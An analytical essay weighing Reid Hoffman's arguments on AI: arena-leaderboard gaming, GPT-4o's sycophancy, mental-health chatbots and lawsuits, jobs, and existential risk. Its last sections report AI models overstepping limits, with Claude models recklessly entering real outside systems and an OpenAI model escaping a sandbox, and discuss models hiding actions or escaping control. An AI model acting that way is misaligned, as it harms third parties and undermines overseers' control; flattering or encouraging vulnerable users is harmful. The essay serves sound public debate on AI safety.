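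According to The Decoder, the organizers also say that they rank only the version a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing and points out that a company can still use the private scores to choose which version to release, so the site rewards attempts to game it. New votes after release could remove the part of a score that came from luck, but they would not help if the company had picked the version best adapted to Arena's voters.

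The episode partly supports Hoffman, because outsiders with access to data found the problem and published it. But it also shows that a public contest needs someone to set its rules, although Hoffman likes to tell Europeans that the referee never wins the match. Singh and colleagues want the organizers to ban entrants from withdrawing scores and to limit private entries to perhaps three at a time.

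Even a fair vote would measure the wrong thing for his purpose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings reward answers that persuade typical users and do not measure performance in long exchanges with serious consequences. People may well prefer an answer that flatters or harms them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it within days after complaints. Hoffman could fairly cite this episode as iterative deployment at work, but the experts had noticed something before release that the user trial missed, and ordinary users bore the consequences.

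### Mental-health chatbots

An agreeable chatbot is most dangerous to someone who is unwell. A listener made this point during Bender and Hanna's podcast by joking that he had given a thumbs-up only to AI therapists that endorsed all his nonsense.

Hoffman and Beato write that using language models in mental health care "may involve risks that no one should cavalierly dismiss". They weigh those risks against the hundreds of millions of people who go untreated, and imagine a "clinically tested and proven" therapist available at any hour for $19.99 a month. Bender and Hanna reply that no such product exists. They also say that in the book, Hoffman and Beato never consider training more therapists or addressing causes of distress such as poverty and poor housing. Those are good policies, but they take years, and Hoffman's question about who will help people in the meantime deserves an answer.

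Later that month, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), which tested something like the product he had imagined. The chatbot, Therabot, was one they had trained on therapy dialogues written with experts. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

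Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

The comparison with a waiting list cannot show how much of the gain came from Therabot's methods and how much from attention or hope. The researchers also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot. The trial is good evidence for a supervised service but provides little evidence of how Therabot would perform without supervision.

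Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, studied chatbots without such supervision. They drew standards of good practice from guidelines for therapists, then gave the models descriptions of people with various conditions and messages a patient might send. The models expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. They also replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time to messages showing symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts, while human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Some models missed a veiled sign of suicidal intent and answered the literal question.

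This experiment measured chatbots' replies, not patient outcomes, so it does not contradict the Dartmouth trial. Some of the worst replies came from commercial chatbots sold for therapy, which suggests that selling a chatbot for therapy does not guarantee good replies. Therabot had evidence from a trial and people checking its work, but most people who confide in a chatbot use one without either.

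The most serious accusations concern ChatGPT, a general product. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

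Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. These are allegations, and individual cases cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good across more than a billion users.

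*Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025) reports Hoffman's hope that AI could ease social isolation because it is "infinitely patient". But on the day the Raine suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A patient chatbot makes long conversations easy, and a lonely or distressed person is likely to have them.

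"Clinically tested and proven," Hoffman's own phrase, is a sensible standard. But requiring developers to meet it before offering therapy would be a form of the prior approval that *Superagency* argues against.

### Jobs and "AI for All Americans"

Hoffman's position on jobs and living costs changed during 2026. In April he predicted that people would blame AI for "just about everything". Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) reports his claim that rising electricity costs had "no correlation" with data centers. He also attributed recent graduates' difficulty finding work to tariffs, wars and the uncertainty they cause.

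The evidence on graduates is less favorable to Hoffman. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The team controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, as tariffs often do, so Hoffman's explanation cannot easily account for the gap. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson and ADP have since set up a live dashboard to follow the trend.

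Evidence on the economy as a whole supports Hoffman better. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as finding "no sign of economy-wide job destruction". Forecasts are gloomier. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

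By September Hoffman was addressing these worries directly. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) argues that the country has a "dual mandate" to bring prosperity to most people and to keep its lead in AI, while keeping the public safe. He criticizes extreme accelerationists for offering little more than a promise of eventual abundance to a worker who loses a job in 2027 or a graduate looking for a first one, and for rarely offering to pay the costs of the transition themselves.

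Data centers are his main example. He describes technology executives who predict mass job losses and then ask a town for a thirty-year tax break, a secrecy agreement and new power lines that other customers pay for. He writes that people are right to reject such a deal. He wants communities near a proposed data center to decide whether it is built, and local governments to negotiate the terms in public. He opposes blanket moratoriums because a town that refuses to negotiate gives up tax revenue and jobs while the computing moves elsewhere.

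The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* proposes a similar approach and cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data center near their homes. Residents who oppose a data center have some bargaining power, provided their officials are willing to refuse a deal.

The essay also says accelerationists believe that higher electricity bills have "nothing to do with data centers", and that data centers have raised costs by 20% in places like New Jersey. Five months earlier, in April, Hoffman had expressed much the same view he now criticizes. His two statements can be reconciled, since a national average can hide large local increases. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites a 2025 projection by Carnegie Mellon researchers that data-center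 growth could raise bills by 8% nationally and by up to 25% in some regions. But Hoffman's flat denial in April would have misled a family in one of those regions.

His other proposals would widen access to AI itself. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), relays a Washington Post interview in which he suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal problems. He also wanted wider use of AI in public services, and cooperation between government and industry so that people would not wait a generation for the benefits. He had shown some interest in public provision before, when he joined a call for public data sets and incentives to develop small AI models, as Kahn (2025) reports in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*.

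Hoffman concedes a good deal in the essay. *Superagency* predicts that the benefits of AI will spread through use, but he now says governments and companies must negotiate to make sure ordinary people receive them. In January 2025 he told Goldman that the market generally decides how much disruption a society accepts. He now wants towns to be able to refuse data centers, though he has not extended that right to AI products.

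Hoffman has conceded less on the concentration of wealth. Free assistants would give more people access to AI and could save a poor family a lawyer's fee or a wasted trip to a clinic, but they would not replace a lost wage or give the family a share in the companies that profit. They could also bring more business to OpenAI and Anthropic, in which he invests, depending on who supplied the assistants and who paid for them.

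## The charge that he plays down catastrophic risk

Hoffman accepts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. His critics say he still treats it like a fault in a car that engineers can fix after the first crashes.

Much of this criticism concerns a view Hoffman shares with most of the AI industry, and little of it names him. One exception comes from Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who went on Hoffman's podcast and debated him.

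### How his statements have changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* counted more than 1,100 notable signatories and quoted the letter's warning about "digital minds" that even their creators could not reliably control.

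In September 2023, Hoffman called demands to halt AI development "foolish" and "anti-humanist" (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). That December, he told a Fortune conference that people should pay attention to the risks, but that "the real important thing is to not fumble the future". Sternlicht (2023), in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, summarized him as believing that AI's risks were "merely speed bumps". She reported interference in the 2024 election as the danger that worried him.

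Hoffman was more cautious about autonomous AI. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, he said society shouldn't necessarily let bots operate autonomously, because nobody could be certain they were safe. He set aside the question of existential risk.

According to Shortform's summary, *Superagency* argues that the real risk is democratic societies withdrawing from AI and leaving it to less benevolent actors. Two days after the book's publication, the host of Hoffman's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations asked him to argue the doomers' case. He did so fairly, saying that machines might become much smarter than people, and that either hostile humans would then direct them or the machines would decide that people were in the way. He added that it was "not at all clear" that anyone would ever build a superintelligence. He was less fair to academics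 who find the scale of AI frightening, saying that they did not understand how it worked.

That dismissal looks weaker given Hoffman's own essay of September 2026. He notes that researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared their employers were mismanaging the risk of extinction, and he writes that "there is genuine existential risk". He also applauds a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow advances in the most powerful models and place independent evaluators inside laboratories.

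Hoffman asked for a more measured approach to the question of slowing down AI in a Washington Post interview, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026). He acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defenses and speed up vaccine development.

By December Hoffman was predicting a "cyber hurricane" for 2027, though he still opposed slowing AI development. Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman put the chance of having to rewrite the internet, because AI might break its encryption, at "above 0%".

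Hoffman still opposes a halt, though his language has changed a great deal since 2023. His position on a partial slowdown is less clear. He praised one in September, but in December he gave a reason against slowing down that would apply to any slowdown. Perhaps he objects only to a full stop and would accept a pace that the leading companies agreed among themselves and evaluators checked.

### How likely he thinks it is

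Hoffman has described the size of the danger only loosely. In the AP interview published by Fortune, he said he compares risks with the drive to the airport and doesn't worry much about anything at that level. Taken literally, this is a very strict standard, because a 20-mile drive carries roughly a one in four million chance of a death at the American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Few people who study AI would put the chance of an existential catastrophe near that low. Hoffman said one should put more energy into "navigating and steering" for a larger, existential risk.

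In Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, Hoffman told Raskin that the chance of the danger Raskin described was "above zero", and called that stunning. He rejected a 60% chance of extinction, a figure he attributed to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, saying that only a massive asteroid on a direct course for Earth would justify such a number. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at one in ten thousand could both agree with these statements, but they would probably want very different policies.

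### When nobody can correct the fault

Iterative deployment assumes that people survive each mistake and can learn from it. That holds for a chatbot that gives bad answers, but it would not hold for a system that permanently escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic that civilization did not survive.

Small risks of this kind add up. If each release has a chance p of an unrecoverable failure, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in n releases is:

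1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18% over twenty releases and about 63% over a hundred. A developer with an excellent record of nineteen releases without a disaster would still face the same 1% risk on the twentieth.

The best reply on Hoffman's behalf is that releases aren't independent, because developers learn from each one. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every release, the total over twenty releases would be only about 2%. But developers can learn only from failures people survive, and those lessons help prevent a catastrophe only if the failures resemble the ones people wouldn't survive. More capable systems may also fail in new ways, so the risk could rise from one release to the next even as developers learn.

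Hoffman accepts this reasoning in one case, the publication of model weights. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot but cannot take back weights it has published, so he wants caution before anyone publishes them. He has since cited the October 2026 attack that heated supermarket refrigerators across France as an example of the harm he fears. He told Lichtenberg's magazine that the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. France blames a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. If irreversibility justifies caution about weights, it should also justify caution about any other release that nobody could undo.

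Hoffman responds to calls for delay by saying that slowing down does not help anyone predict the future. He is right that waiting achieves nothing by itself, and delay helps only if people use the time to make each release safer. In the illustration, twenty releases carry the same 18% risk over twenty years as over five, provided each one is still as dangerous.

They can do some of that without predicting much. Hoffman's own forecast about encryption is a good example. He says the encryption built into chips will take the longest to fix, because "hardware is slower and harder to fix". Chipmakers would benefit from an extra year even if nobody knew when the first serious attack would come. Hoffman prefers to direct more computing power and effort toward defense, which would help, but people would still have to replace the vulnerable chips.

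He also told Raskin that developers should improve control of AI, but that 100% control was "a chimera", since programmers had never got formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, to work effectively. This is a reasonable warning against demanding certainty. It also strengthens the case for caution, because if control will always be incomplete, the damage a system could do when it fails matters more.

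### Who would slow down

Hoffman also objects to a pause because not everyone would obey it. He told Raskin that pause letters were "frankly dumb", because the people who care about humanity might slow down while everyone else carried on, leaving the careless to shape the technology. In his 2026 essay, he makes the same point about nations, warning that a moratorium by the well-intentioned would move power toward "less accountable hands", including China's.

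Events after the 2023 letter support Hoffman. No leading laboratory took the proposed six-month pause, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year.

Earlier in the conversation, Raskin had argued that talk of a race with China assumes the winner will have a weapon it can control, though no developer has yet shown that it can control one. If he is right, coming first could be as dangerous as coming second. He wanted developers to coordinate so that competition would not determine how they build AI, but he did not defend a simple pause. He thought humanity could not muddle through as it had before. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the Industrial Revolution, citing child labor and lead poisoning, and said the same performance with AI would earn an F. Hoffman agreed that people needed a much better grade and thought AI could help them get it.

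They were discussing a more recent letter, probably the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Hoffman said that even 80% or 90% of developers would never slow down at the same time. That became less certain in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and, ПРАЙМ reports, both Musk and Sam Altman supported the idea. Hoffman himself wrote that Altman's agreement "shows that collaboration is possible". But support from three American executives is far from an actual slowdown, and no Chinese company joined them.

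Hoffman's case also works better against some proposals than others. His warning about an "absolute moratorium" does not address the more modest proposal in an open letter by employees of the leading laboratories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the letter because it separates "pacing" from a pause or shutdown, and because it calls for laying the groundwork for a later intervention without demanding one immediately.

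It applies more directly to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and called for a pause in training the most advanced models at a conference in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hoffman could use this argument, since he already fears a society of "perfect control". The surveillance needed would depend on what the ban covered. Inspectors could watch a few enormous data centers without watching everyone's computer, but that would not be enough if people learned to train dangerous models on modest equipment.

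### Whether AI lowers the total risk

Hoffman also makes an argument that would justify building AI even if it might destroy humanity. According to notes on a video interview, *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, he says people should ask whether AI makes the total of all existential risks larger or smaller. AI adds some chance of a superintelligent machine going out of control. But humanity already faces pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and AI could help with many of them. He thinks AI would make the total much smaller.

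This is the right way to set up the question, and the answer depends on the numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a well-known set in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. If the risks are independent, everything other than AI accounts for about 7.4%:

1 − (5/6) / (9/10) ≈ 7.4%

On these figures, Hoffman's claim fails. Even if AI removed every other danger, humanity would have exchanged a 7.4% risk for a 10% one.

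A lower estimate of the danger from AI changes the result. If AI itself has a chance a of causing a catastrophe, and removes a share s of the other risk, the total becomes:

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − 7.4% × (1 − s))

AI makes humanity safer if this total is below 7.4%. The table shows the share of other risks that AI would have to remove to break even.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | Share of other risk it must remove |
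|---|---|
| 1% | about 13% |
| 3% | about 39% |
| 5% | about 66% |
| 10% | impossible |

At 1%, then, Hoffman could easily be right. Ord's figures are one person's judgments, and he has since reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI have changed. His estimates were also for a world with AI, so his 7.4% may already include some of the help Hoffman expects from it.

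Hoffman's examples differ greatly in importance. Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million, so removing it would barely affect the total. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nearly half of all non-AI risk. Much therefore depends on whether AI helps vaccine makers more than it helps weapon makers. Hoffman says that people can already create devastating biological weapons without AI and that AI is the only real defense he can see. But he also accepts that AI might make such weapons easier to build, and a vaccine still has to be manufactured and distributed after it is designed.

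AI can increase other risks as well as reduce them. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to human-level AI. It attributes half of that to causes other than loss of control of AI, such as AI making nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. Anyone who counts AI's help against pandemics as a benefit should also take these added risks into account.

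The comparison may also be the wrong one, because hardly anyone in the debate expects a world without AI. The practical choice is between faster and slower development, and slower development would bring most of the same protections later. Spread evenly, a 7.4% risk over a century is about 0.08% a year, so a five-year delay would add at most about 0.4 percentage points of risk from other causes. If the delay reduced the risk from AI by more than that, say from 3% to 2.5%, humanity would be safer overall.

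This calculation leaves out two things that matter to Hoffman. One is the people who would suffer or die in those five years without a treatment. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the suffering before a good AI medical assistant arrives is "all on us". The other is the possibility that a delay would let a more reckless developer take the lead and increase the risk that the delay was meant to reduce.

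### The incidents and pause of 2026

Events at the two AI developers in which Hoffman invests have since provided some evidence on whether companies can correct dangerous faults. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

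OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

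Hoffman can reasonably cite both episodes in support of his view. Discussion beforehand had not prevented the mistakes, and the companies learned about the weaknesses by running their systems. Both published what they found, and OpenAI also rebuilt its safeguards.

But the faults were survivable, and the companies could see them. That might not have been true of a model that hid what it was doing or could copy itself beyond its developer's reach. The organizations whose systems Claude entered also had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), so the September incident happened after the company had begun to tighten its rules.

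OpenAI's remedy is also awkward for Hoffman because the company decided that it had to stop work before it could safely continue. It then introduced internal approvals that a model must pass before it can advance, which Hoffman could support without wanting a government license. The pause lasted eleven days, too short to show whether a longer one would let a rival take the lead.

Experts disagree about what such incidents mean. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, about an OpenAI model that broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that summer. They disagreed over whether to blame a rogue AI or human error. The answer affects the remedy, because better engineering can fix a badly built sandbox, but a model inclined to ignore its limits needs different training. Anthropic's account includes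 both problems, since people made the connection and the models acted recklessly once they had it.

Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, and that corporate self-regulation would not work. Hoffman partly agrees with them. His proposed audits would help officials learn about near misses but would not give them the power to stop a training run, a decision that was OpenAI's alone in September.
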